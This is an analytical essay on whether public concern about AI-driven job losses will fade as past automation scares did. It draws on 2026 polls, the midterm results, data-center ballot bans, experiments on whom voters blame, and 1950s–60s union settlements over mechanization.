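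Yang's defeat supports the view that concern about automation fades in good times. He spent two years making an articulate case to Democrats that machines were taking their jobs, and with unemployment at 3.5 percent nearly all of them voted for someone else. But voters were also judging Yang as a candidate. He had no political record, and many Democrats that year mainly wanted someone who could beat Trump. Some of his support may also have come from people who liked the idea of $1,000 a month and cared little about robots. Voters' reasons are also hard to determine. Pollsters at the Iowa caucuses asked people to choose the most important of four issues (health care, climate change, income inequality and foreign policy), and automation wasn't an option.

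The pandemic then tested the link with unemployment more severely. The unemployment rate rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to 14.8 percent in April, the highest since the Depression, yet automation nearly vanished from national politics. Everyone knew the pandemic had closed restaurants. In March Congress approved payments of $1,200 to most adults, more than Yang's monthly dividend, but as pandemic relief. This seems to support Hall's condition that voters must have a clear story blaming the technology, since an 11-point rise in unemployment without one did not make automation a bigger issue.

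### The labor market at the end of 2026

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), though hiring had stalled and payrolls had slipped slightly. That rate is low by past standards and half a point below the late-2025 peak, so unemployment fell during the year in which AI became a prominent campaign subject.

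Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so companies have blamed AI for about three in every thousand. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend. By these figures, the construction jobs AI has added may outnumber the layoffs attributed to it, though most went to different people.

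The layoff count could be too high or too low. Some companies may attribute cuts to AI that they would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, while others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so. The count also leaves out people who were never hired, the "silent firings" that Snyder described in 1963. When hiring stalls, unemployment can stay at 4 percent even if new graduates search for months, because people who already have jobs are fairly safe.

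### Worry and salience in the polls

Worry about AI and jobs is widespread. In August 2025, 71 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Pew found almost the same share in 2017 with a differently worded question about robots. Weinberg's *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* cites an April 2025 Pew report in which 64 percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of the AI experts surveyed.

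By the fall of 2026 most people also wanted the government to act. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was job loss, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. Yang had used the same example in 2019.

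Polls on how much an issue matters give very different results depending on how pollsters ask the question. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff, and Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports October figures from Gallup and AP-NORC.

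| Poll | What people answered | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl, April | The three issues that staff think matter most to voters | 6% (with data centers) | Cost of living, 93% |
| Navigator, May | The one issue Congress should put first | 1% | Conflict with Iran, 2% |
| Gallup, October | Issues "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data centers only) | Iran, 47% |
| AP-NORC, October | All the most important issues in their vote | 35% | Iran, 64%; economy, 85% |

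The 1 percent and 35 percent in this table, five months apart, are not comparable because they come from different kinds of question. The conflict with Iran scored 2 percent when people had to pick a single issue and 64 percent when they could name as many as they liked. The war may have grown more important to voters in between, but most of that gap must come from the question. In the AP-NORC poll, the shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, Iran and AI add up to 337 percent, so the average person named more than three of those five. An issue that 35 percent of people name when they can name as many as they like is still a minor one.

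Pew's October survey supports that reading. In it, 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues, according to China's Xinhua news agency (黄 2026, *国际观察丨美国中期选举*). The economy also tops Gallup's list, along with health care and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

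These rankings may understate concern about jobs. Someone who fears losing work to AI could reasonably answer "the economy", just as a miner replaced by a machine in 1961 would probably have answered "unemployment". Pollsters could check by asking people who choose the economy what worries them about it. But unemployment is now 4 percent and the cost of living is nearly level with the economy at the top of AP-NORC's list, so most of them are more likely to be worried about prices than about jobs.

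### Hall's reading six months later

Hall wrote in a May 2026 essay in Free Systems that a backlash against AI had not begun. Hall's reasons were that voters did not rank AI among their 20 most important issues, politicians were not pushing a radical agenda, and the parties disagreed once pollsters asked about specific policies. In an April Fox News poll that had people name their top issue in their own words, no more than 1 percent could have said AI. David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose, had found that AI was the fastest-rising issue as of January, but pollsters told Hall that the rise had not continued.

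AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in Pew's list and outside the top 20 in an earlier one. These rankings are not directly comparable, but in October AI ranked well behind the issues that usually decide elections.

The point about politicians became outdated sooner. In May, Hall could write that no state or federal bill both anticipated job losses on the scale AI executives were predicting and proposed populist measures in response. Casar's bill to tax AI companies and pay for public jobs followed in August. In November, voters went further on data centers, approving outright bans.

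The gap between the parties on specific AI policies has not yet given either side a clear advantage. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI. People who care a great deal about AI but see no difference between the candidates on it have no reason to base their vote on it.

The bans on data centers meet Hall's definition of backlash, but they came without the two-point rise in unemployment that Hall had expected first. Hall treated data centers as a separate matter, so the prediction could still hold if it applies only to a backlash over jobs. It would then be narrower than it first appeared, because it wouldn't cover other demands to restrict the AI industry.

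### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. It describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with job losses among the concerns that both parties campaigned on. Automation can therefore enter a national campaign at 4 percent unemployment, but it is much less clear whether it moved many votes.

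Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. In the AI newsletter Transformer, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) says this was not "the AI election" and that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) argues that technology is no longer a side issue, because candidates now have to take a position on it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, goes furthest, treating the result as an endorsement of guardrails on AI in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). That reading is to be expected from a member of the winning party who has co-written an AI bill.

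Hashim's account fits the national evidence best. Trump's approval was 32 percent in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll and 36 percent in a later AP-NORC poll. The country was at war with Iran, and the tax credits that had lowered health insurance premiums for 22 million people had expired at the end of 2025. The health research group KFF estimated that people who had received the credits would pay 114 percent more on average to keep the same plan. A president's party could expect to lose badly in those conditions even if AI were not an issue.

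The ballot measures are stronger evidence, because people voted directly on the subject. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts 41 measures on data centers, and voters chose to restrict, halt or ban them in all but one. Merchant, a critic of the industry, quotes a Semafor report that the votes took place in more than 30 localities across nine states. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The results probably overstate how the country would vote, because opponents in these places had managed to get a measure onto the ballot. Still, they agree with a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their own community and 21 percent supported one.

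Semafor found that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 of about 500 federal and gubernatorial races, or roughly one in four. The advertisements show that campaigns thought this message would work, but not that it did, and many of those Democrats would have won anyway.

Data centers are easier to vote on than lost jobs. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac observed that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". A county can refuse a data center a building permit, and residents can vote on the project without knowing whether the forecasts about AI are right, but they can't hold a local referendum on whether an insurance company in another state should hire fewer clerks. Jobs were an issue in the 2026 campaign, but the votes known to be about AI concerned land, water and electricity.

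Congress may still act on AI. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January, and Hashim expects a strong bill on the safety of advanced models within months. Voters who cared mostly about prices and the war have elected a majority that cares about AI. Issues can also become law this way when unemployment is low, although this route is more likely to produce a law about testing AI models than one about displaced workers.

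### How much three finished episodes can prove

The first three episodes faded. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened *s* times in *n* similar trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If AI is treated as a fourth similar episode, the chance that concern about it will fade too is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent.

The formula assumes that every episode has the same unknown chance *p* of fading, and it treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before looking at the record. Three fades in a row then have a probability of *p*³, which averages 1/4 over all those values. Four in a row have a probability of *p*⁴, which averages 1/5. Dividing 1/5 by 1/4 gives a 4/5 chance of a fourth fade after three.

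Even if both assumptions were true, three cases would be weak evidence. If each episode had only an even chance of fading, all three would still fade one time in eight. The formula itself implies a 5 percent chance that *p* is below 47 percent.

The assumptions are not true. One episode took place in a depression, one in a period of moderate unemployment and one during a long recovery. The machines and workers also differed. Someone who thinks AI can eventually do most office work has no reason to think it is as likely to fade as a political issue as the bottle machine or the Transferobot.

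A more basic problem is how people choose the cases. They call an episode finished only after the subject has left national politics, so a list of finished episodes contains only ones that faded. All three were therefore certain to have faded. If one had never ended, people would count it as the present episode.

Outside events also helped end these episodes. The Second World War ended the first, and the escalation in Vietnam coincided with the end of the second. The pandemic began a few weeks after Yang withdrew. Nobody knows how long automation would have remained a political issue otherwise. If national emergencies end these episodes, forecasting emergencies is more useful than forecasting the jobless rate. The war with Iran is weak evidence against that idea, since candidates still campaigned on AI in 2026. But unlike the Second World War, it has not drawn millions of workers into the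 armed forces.

A forecast that concern will fade needs a date. The three episodes lasted about 13, 11 and 7 years. A fourth of similar length, counting from 2023, would end between 2030 and 2036, after at least one more presidential election. Concern could therefore fade as predicted, but only after the election in which it mattered most. The record is more useful for seeing what accompanied each decline in concern than for estimating the odds of another.

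### Figures that would decide the point

The 2028 presidential election is the next large test. The unemployment rate and how highly voters rank AI among their priorities will matter most, and different combinations of the two would support different views.

| | AI remains a minor issue | AI is among voters' top five issues |
|---|---|---|
| **Unemployment below 5%** | Fits the view that concern needs joblessness | AI has broken the earlier pattern |
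| **Unemployment of 6% or more** | Counts against Hall's threshold, as 1975 and 1982 do against any simple link | Fits Hall's threshold and leaves open what happens in good times |

The limits are arbitrary, though the 6 percent limit is November's rate plus Hall's two points. The top right cell would be the most informative because it has no clear precedent. Kennedy campaigned on automation when unemployment was above 5 percent, and Yang did so unsuccessfully when it was 3.5 percent.

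To fill in the columns, pollsters need to repeat the same questions. Navigator's figure of 1 percent from May 2026 is a good baseline because it comes from voters who could choose only one issue. Even a rise to 5 percent would be notable. In the primaries, the baseline would be Yang's 2.8 percent in New Hampshire. If a candidate who campaigned mainly on AI and jobs won 15 percent there with unemployment still near 4 percent, that would be stronger evidence against the fading view than any survey of how worried voters are.

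The unemployment rate misses people who stop looking for work, so the hiring of recent graduates and the share of adults in the labor force matter as much. If those measures worsened and polls showed more concern about AI, defenders of the older pattern could argue that joblessness had caused the concern and the official rate had missed it. For the test to be fair, they would have to say now which measure of unemployment they mean.

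## Whom do voters blame for jobs lost to machines?

The five views also differ over blame. Workers who lose jobs to AI will blame foreigners if the past is a guide, or the companies that make and use AI if it breaks the pattern. The studies of local votes cannot settle this. Surveys and experiments come closer, but most of them measure which policies people favor, and researchers infer blame from the answers. That inference can be wrong, because a worker may blame a machine for a layoff and still want a tariff if no candidate offers any other remedy.

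### Experiments on earlier machines

Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether telling people about jobs lost to machines changes their political views. People who learned about the threat from automation kept their views on immigration and trade and were no likelier to support retraining, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). In Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), Zhang writes that raising awareness of automation "did not decrease opposition to globalization." The results, which Zhang published in 2022, suggest that ignorance of automation is not the only reason people blame foreigners for lost jobs.

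Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, got a different result in another survey experiment on Americans. People who learned that automation had caused job losses became less likely to support nationalist policies. The information made them more anxious on average, but they did not feel that robots threatened them personally. The results may differ because Zhang gave people forecasts about the future of work, which are easier to dismiss, while Ladreit told them what had caused job losses that had already happened.

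For *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, Mutz (2021) ran two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which some people read that trade had cost jobs and others read that automation had. The stated cause affected people's support for international trade, how upset the loss made them, and whether they thought tariffs could bring factory jobs back. Blaming trade for even a single lost job increased white Americans' sense of national superiority. Mutz also found that in 2018 trade still got most of the blame for lost factory jobs in public discussion.

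In *Misattributed blame*, Wu (2022) used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey in which people described their work in their own words. Wu matched about 2,650 of these descriptions to detailed occupations and gave each person Frey and Osborne's estimate of the probability that their occupation would be computerized. Workers whose own jobs were at higher risk were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose new trade agreements, even after Wu controlled for education, income, party, nationalism and feelings about other ethnic groups. Wu's estimates imply that if 40 percent of workers at no risk wanted less immigration, about 51 percent of otherwise similar workers at the highest risk would. If 40 percent of workers at no risk opposed new trade agreements, about 48 percent of those at the highest risk would.

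Imports may have threatened the same workers, which would have given them good reason to oppose trade. Wu repeated the analysis with people whose jobs face little competition from imports, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, and the link was about as strong. That makes misplaced blame more plausible, but a survey taken once can't show that the risk caused the attitude, and nobody asked these workers whom they blamed. Only three of the 3,650 people who named the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. It seems more likely that most of the workers at risk had never thought about machines than that they had considered machines and blamed foreigners instead.

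### The same layoff with three causes

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, asked roughly 3,500 American adults to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people. Each person was told, at random, that the company was moving production abroad, replacing workers with new technology, or going bankrupt. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, offshoring raised the rating by 1.4 points and new technology by 0.85.

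Americans already thought politicians should do something about jobs lost to machines before ChatGPT came out. The survey ended ten months earlier, in January 2022. They felt more strongly about jobs that went abroad. When people then rated the kinds of leader who could prevent the layoffs, only offshoring increased the appeal of someone willing to use force, ignore the rules or upset the rest of the country. The increase was small, at 0.23 points on the same scale.

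The gap between offshoring and automation has at least two explanations, which imply different things about AI. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argued in an earlier draft of *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that offshoring angers people because an identifiable group of outsiders gains from it, while nobody comparable gains from automation. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) look at remedies instead. The voters whom populist politicians court agree about limiting imports but disagree about limiting automation, so a politician who attacks machines divides supporters.

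If the first explanation is right, AI should draw more blame than robots did, because its makers are a small, visible group who benefit from it. If the second is right, the amount of blame depends on whether voters come to agree about restricting AI.

### Surveys about AI

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports a November 2023 survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Each person read four of 81 partly hypothetical scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed jobs and prices, and rated possible policy responses from 1 to 5. In one scenario, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25 percent more jobs in data science. According to the researchers' own essay on the results, republished by Vandenbroeck as *The Coming AI Backlash*, retraining rated highest, at about 4, followed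 by regulation. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2.

Among Republicans, limits on immigration ranked first, with an average of 4.0. This is weak evidence that people who lose work to AI will turn on foreigners, because many Republicans wanted less immigration before anyone asked them about AI. Everyone in the survey read a scenario, so the averages can't show whether jobs lost to AI increased support for the limits. In an experiment by Wu that the essay mentions, hearing that robots threatened jobs made Republicans more hostile to immigrants and Democrats more hostile to trade, and almost nobody wanted to slow AI itself.

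Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez, with two colleagues, found more hostility to AI. They sorted 6,056 Americans and Canadians by their beliefs about who gains and loses from it. A substantial group thought that AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People with such beliefs, which already follow party lines, preferred policies that delay job losses over those that help workers adapt. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, suggests that policies to delay job losses could include heavy regulation or outright bans.

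The largest of the AI experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested how politicians could use such beliefs. It surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read no statement. The others read a short statement in which an invented politician predicted that AI and automation would create jobs, predicted that they would destroy jobs, or presented both views. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and could choose one of three online petitions to sign.

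| Change compared with people who read nothing | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Mention job losses as a reason | −2.9 points | +5.5 points | +12.1 points |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | No clear change |

Among people who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic speech persuaded some people that government should act, but it did not make more of them willing to sign. About 3 percent of the whole sample actually signed a petition, and about half of those chose the balanced one. In a smaller follow-up about two months later, the statements no longer had a measurable effect on policy views. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have had good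 reason to avoid the subject.

That conclusion was reasonable for 2024 but fits 2026 less well, because candidates of both parties did campaign on AI that year. The invented politician also had no known party, while real speeches come from Democrats and Republicans whose voters will take their side. This may explain why the statements moved people's opinions toward the middle, while Borwein and colleagues found opinion dividing by party. The experiment is of limited use on blame because none of the nine policies people could choose concerned trade or immigration, so nobody could direct their anger at foreigners. They could choose to tax firms that use robots or to break up the big technology companies, but support for restraining those companies rose by about the same amount whichever statement people had read.

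### Seeing AI do one's own job

People may react differently when they see what AI can do in their own work. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment, led by Massimo Anelli, in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The video affected support for a tax on automation and for regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is probably the best sign so far that people can make demands aimed at AI itself, which is how Hall defines backlash. However, we can't tell whom workers hold responsible from their support for regulating AI.

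Using AI seems to have a different effect. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a study in which some of 1,041 working-age British adults used generative AI. Those who used it did not feel more at risk and came to like the technology better, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. A car worker in 1985 had no use for a welding robot at home, but a clerk whose employer replaces her with software may rely on similar software every evening. This familiarity could protect AI companies from some of the blame they attract by being well known.

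People who expect AI to take their own job are not always the most hostile to it. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of roughly 5,700 people in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India, found that workers who reported more exposure in their own jobs sometimes viewed AI's broader effects more favorably. But when the survey measured harm to jobs across a respondent's whole industry, people who value work for its own sake judged AI's political impact more negatively in all four countries. Battiston and colleagues also found that respondents worried more about society than about themselves. If that holds, the people angriest about AI may not be the ones it displaces.

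Actual votes offer little sign of blame so far. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared county votes for president in 2020 and 2024. Democrats did better where employers' demand for AI skills had grown most. An increase of about a tenth of a percentage point in AI jobs' share of vacancies went with 3.4 more points for the Democrats. The researchers think that moderate voters were rewarding the party in the White House for a strong local economy, and that educated workers had moved in. Such a large effect from so few vacancies probably partly reflects other strengths of these counties, though the study controlled for several. In any case, the study looked at places that gained jobs from AI, and places that lose jobs could vote quite differently.

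### A brand and a famous executive

Voters can blame AI companies and their executives by name because they are famous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, a separate essay from the Magistro team's, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "whole categories of jobs" will disappear, and a major customer, Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase, as saying that AI "will eliminate jobs". A laid-off bank clerk could easily connect the loss to Altman for the software or to Dimon for buying it.

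These executives are a visible group of winners, as the first explanation requires, but they are not foreigners. The experiments by Mutz and by Baccini and colleagues show that Americans react strongly when jobs go to people in other countries. They don't show that Americans feel the same way about rich Americans, whom the left has long criticized and the right has criticized less consistently.

Pollsters can also create a culprit by the way they word a question. In March 2026, the Democratic-leaning firm Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about AI. Fifty-seven percent thought it was moving too fast, but slightly more were optimistic about its future (44 percent) than pessimistic (41 percent). ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, objects to a question in Blue Rose's polling. People had to choose between helping workers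 at the expense of technology companies' profits and giving those companies incentives "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". The objection is fair, because the answers show which side people are likely to take in a conflict between workers and technology companies, but the wording had already set the two against each other.

### When the employer says it was AI

Companies themselves increasingly attribute layoffs to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons employers give for announced cuts. In June 2026, employers attributed 14,029 cuts to AI, or 31 percent of the total, according to the news site Forkast. They attributed about 101,700 cuts to AI in the first half of the year.

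Few people who lose jobs blame AI. In early 2026 Gallup asked workers who were unemployed after a layoff to describe the main cause in their own words, and 1 percent named AI. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports a higher figure from the summer of 2025, when 13 percent of people who had lost a job in the past year thought AI had played a part and 73 percent thought it had not. Verasight surveyed only 139 such people, so the 13 percent is a rough estimate.

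The gap between 31 percent and 1 percent probably exists mostly because announced cuts are a small part of all layoffs, and most people who lose a job worked for a firm that never announced any. Forkast instead treats the gap as a disconnect between what firms say and what their former workers experience. Employers attributed about 17,000 cuts a month to AI in the first half of 2026, which is 1 percent of the 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in an ordinary month, the same share as Gallup's. The two figures cover somewhat different people and months, but they give no reason to think that workers disbelieve employers who name AI.

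Employers who attribute layoffs to AI may be wrong. The Washington Times (2026) reports a Careerminds survey in which roughly a third of companies that had made AI-focused layoffs later rehired for between 25 and 50 percent of the jobs they had cut. Some of these companies may have used AI as an excuse and others may have overestimated the software, but we can't tell which from the rehiring alone.

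Voters can blame AI for layoffs it did not cause, since a layoff notice that names AI will anger people whether or not it is accurate. If the public decides that AI is mostly an excuse, blame should shift from the technology to the managers who used it. That would be the reverse of the 1950s, when, as Resnikoff describes, employers could avoid blame for speeding up the line by citing "automation." Firms face few consequences today for naming AI, but if customers boycotted companies that did so, or Congress taxed them, many would give another reason. The official count of AI layoffs could then fall while the real number rose.

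The label also competes with other explanations. In the experiments, researchers tell people why the jobs were lost, and people mostly accept it. In a real layoff, workers may hear one reason from the company, another from the union and perhaps a third from the president. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) found such competing explanations in coverage of General Motors' plan, announced in November 2018, to close several plants. Some outlets reported only the facts, while others repeated Trump's, the company's or the unions' account to varying degrees. Local papers gave more space to the workers and their unions, while the financial press focused on GM's savings and government policy.

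### How strong the evidence is, and what would settle it

Voters seem more likely to blame AI directly than they were to blame earlier machines, though the evidence is only suggestive. It comes mainly from the workers who watched AI do their own tasks and the group that would rather delay job losses than adapt, and less directly from the local votes against data centers. The older studies suggest that voters blame foreigners, but all of them predate generative AI, and only some measured blame. People can also blame several parties at once. A claims adjuster might resent the insurer, the software company and H-1B visa holders, and vote for a candidate who attacks all three.

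None of these studies asked Americans whom they blame when a named company's AI product costs people their jobs. Brutger and Guisinger's design would suit that question well. About 6,000 people in the United States and Canada each read one of five accounts of the GM closings, and then said who was to blame. An AI version could describe an insurer laying off 1,000 office workers and vary only the reason:

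- weak sales
- a move to cheaper staff abroad
- new office machinery
- unnamed AI software
- a well-known AI product, with a quotation from its maker's chief executive
- the same product together with staff abroad

Respondents should say in their own words whom they blame before they see any list, and then choose among policies that include tariffs, visa limits, retraining and a tax on AI companies. If about half of people give a particular answer, detecting a five-point difference between two versions takes roughly 1,600 people per version, or about 9,400 in all. The researchers should survey the same people again a few months later, because the effects that Battiston and colleagues measured did not last.

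If the well-known product drew no more blame than the office machinery, brands and famous executives would matter less than commentators suppose. If most of the blame in the last version fell on foreign targets, the history of trade politics would be a good guide to the politics of AI after all. Baccini and colleagues plan to study reactions to AI job losses next, according to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026).

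Asking people to imagine a layoff is still a poor substitute for studying real ones. Researchers would also need to interview workers at the same companies before and after cuts, some at firms that cited AI and some at firms that gave other reasons, and ask both groups whom they blame and how they vote. The PREPARE Act's requirement to mention AI in WARN notices would make the first group easier to find, but only at firms willing to admit that AI played a role.

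## Who organizes the affected workers, and which party takes up their cause?

Workers who blame a company or a foreign rival for a lost job still need someone to turn the complaint into a demand. The five views differ on who that will be. People who expect Congress to offer only commissions and retraining assume that displaced workers will stay scattered and weak. Those who expect AI to break the pattern think new groups will organize or one party will adopt the cause. In the 1950s and 1960s, unions made most of the demands about machines, and what they won depended largely on how much damage a strike could do.

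### Reuther's guaranteed wage

At the 1955 hearings, Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), asked the government to plan for automation. He did not try to keep machines out of car plants. He described an automatic engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117, according to Time's *The Full Measure*. His main demand of employers was a guaranteed annual wage, under which a company would keep paying workers it had laid off.

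The UAW's *United Automobile Worker* (1954) explained why the union wanted companies to guarantee workers a year's pay. Suppose a machine replaces 100 workers who each earn $4,000 a year. Without a guarantee, the company saves $400,000 in wages in the first year. If it has to pay those workers for a year anyway, it saves nothing until the second, so it would do better to wait until sales were growing and it could move them to other jobs. Once it had won the guarantee, the union planned to make a shorter working week its top priority.

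Reuther got a much smaller version. In 1955 Ford agreed to pay five cents into a fund for each hour worked, and laid-off workers could draw $25 a week from it for up to 26 weeks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ford-UAW SUB Agreement*. General Motors and Chrysler soon followed. Together with state unemployment benefits, the payments came to 60 to 65 percent of take-home pay at General Motors, the Detroit Free Press reported.

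Five cents an hour is about $104 a year for a full-time worker, and a full claim cost $650, so a year's contributions could support roughly one worker in six through a long layoff. That was a real help to workers, but it did little to discourage companies from installing new machines. Ford paid for each hour worked, so it owed less in a week when it laid people off and bore the cost only later, if the fund needed refilling.

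Unions did not win a shorter week, and auto workers still have a 40-hour one. The AFL-CIO, the union federation, campaigned for 30 hours' work at 40 hours' pay, though Reuther doubted that Americans would use the leisure "intelligently" (*The American Interest*). He nevertheless announced in 1957 that the UAW would demand a shorter week with more take-home pay, leading to a four-day week (Time's *The Key to U.S. Industrial Progress*). By the 1958 talks, held in a recession, the union was telling readers of its newspaper, *United Automobile Worker*, that wages came first. The only major new benefit that year was severance pay, which ranged from about one week's wages after two years' service to 30 weeks' after 30 years (Time's *Peace at a Sound Price*). In 1961 the companies also agreed to make up part of the pay that workers lost in weeks when they worked less than full time.

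### The West Coast docks

Longshoremen on the Pacific coast made a more explicit trade. For years their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had enforced rules that limited the size of each load, required men to handle the same cargo more than once and fixed the number in each gang. It gave up most of those rules in October 1960. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed with the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, let employers change methods, bring in machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men", provided they did not speed up the individual worker.

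In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years on top of $1.5 million already saved, or $29 million in all. Part of the money guaranteed a minimum weekly income, and the rest paid for benefits such as early retirement. The yearly payment came to about $330 for each of the roughly 15,000 men on the coast.

The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered when the parties signed, so newer men with a lower registration got nothing. It applied only when new methods had reduced the work, not when a weak economy had reduced cargo. If the money ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. A strike in breach of the agreement could cut the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day, which gave the union a reason to avoid one.

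Trade grew so quickly in the 1960s that longshoremen hardly needed the income guarantee. But shipping containers then let warehouse workers pack cargo far from the port. In July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen struck, and they stayed out for a total of 134 days, the longest longshore strike the country had seen (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Wage Chronology*, 1974). They won 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 for the next class. They also won a tax on containers that outsiders packed near the ports, but a federal judge struck it down within months, so the union secured pay for its members but could not keep the work.

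### Flight engineers and firemen

Two transport disputes reached the president, and one of them also reached Congress. Early jet airliners carried a flight engineer. After a 38-day strike in 1958, Eastern Air Lines agreed to fly with four men in the cockpit, although federal rules required three. In 1961 a presidential commission recommended crews of three, all qualified as pilots. It also recommended that the airlines train the engineers as pilots so they could keep their jobs, and that the engineers' union merge with the much larger pilots' union.

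The flight engineers resisted. In June 1962 Kennedy told reporters that 1,800 strikers could idle 60,000 other employees and ground 40 percent of the nation's airline service. A week later Trans World Airlines (TWA) settled with its engineers, who accepted pilot training in exchange for priority for the third cockpit seat. Eastern's engineers rejected similar terms and struck on June 23.

Eastern shut down for a month. Then it offered the terms to the strikers individually, made a deal with the pilots' union, and began training pilots to do the engineers' work. By August 25 it had told every engineer still on strike that they had been permanently replaced, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Flight Engineers' Internat'l Ass'n v. Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1965). Kennedy had called the strike irresponsible. That November, in *Remarks With the Secretary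 of Labor at the Signing of Contracts* (Kennedy 1962), he cited the TWA settlement as encouragement for other industries facing technological change.

The railroad firemen had a weaker case. They had shoveled coal on steam engines, and diesel engines burned no coal, though firemen still watched the track from the left side of the cab. In 1959 the railroads proposed to remove them from freight trains and rail yards. Commissions, mediators and Kennedy all failed to settle the dispute, and a national strike was due in the summer of 1963. On August 28 Congress banned the strike and ordered a seven-member board to decide the matter. According to Time, it was the first arbitration Congress had imposed in peacetime.

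The board allowed the railroads to eliminate 90 percent of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, with different terms for the men depending on how long they had worked (*Brotherhood of Loc. Fire. & Eng. v. Chicago, B. & QR Co*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1964).

| Fireman's service | What he got |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years | His job until death, retirement, resignation or dismissal for cause |
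| 2 to 10 years | The same, unless the railroad offered a comparable job and paid for the move |
| Between 1 and 2 years | Three months' pay (six months' for two full years) |
| Under 1 year | Five days' pay for each month worked |
| Little or no recent work | A sum equal to his earnings over the previous two years |

The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) predicted that the railroads would dismiss only 3,500 of 40,000 firemen and let the rest leave gradually. The cuts came much faster. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967), the railroads removed 18,000 firemen from their payrolls in about two years, paid $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable jobs for 1,200. When the award expired in 1966, the unions argued that its expiration restored the old rules. The court ruled that the new rules would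 stay in force until the parties bargained for others.

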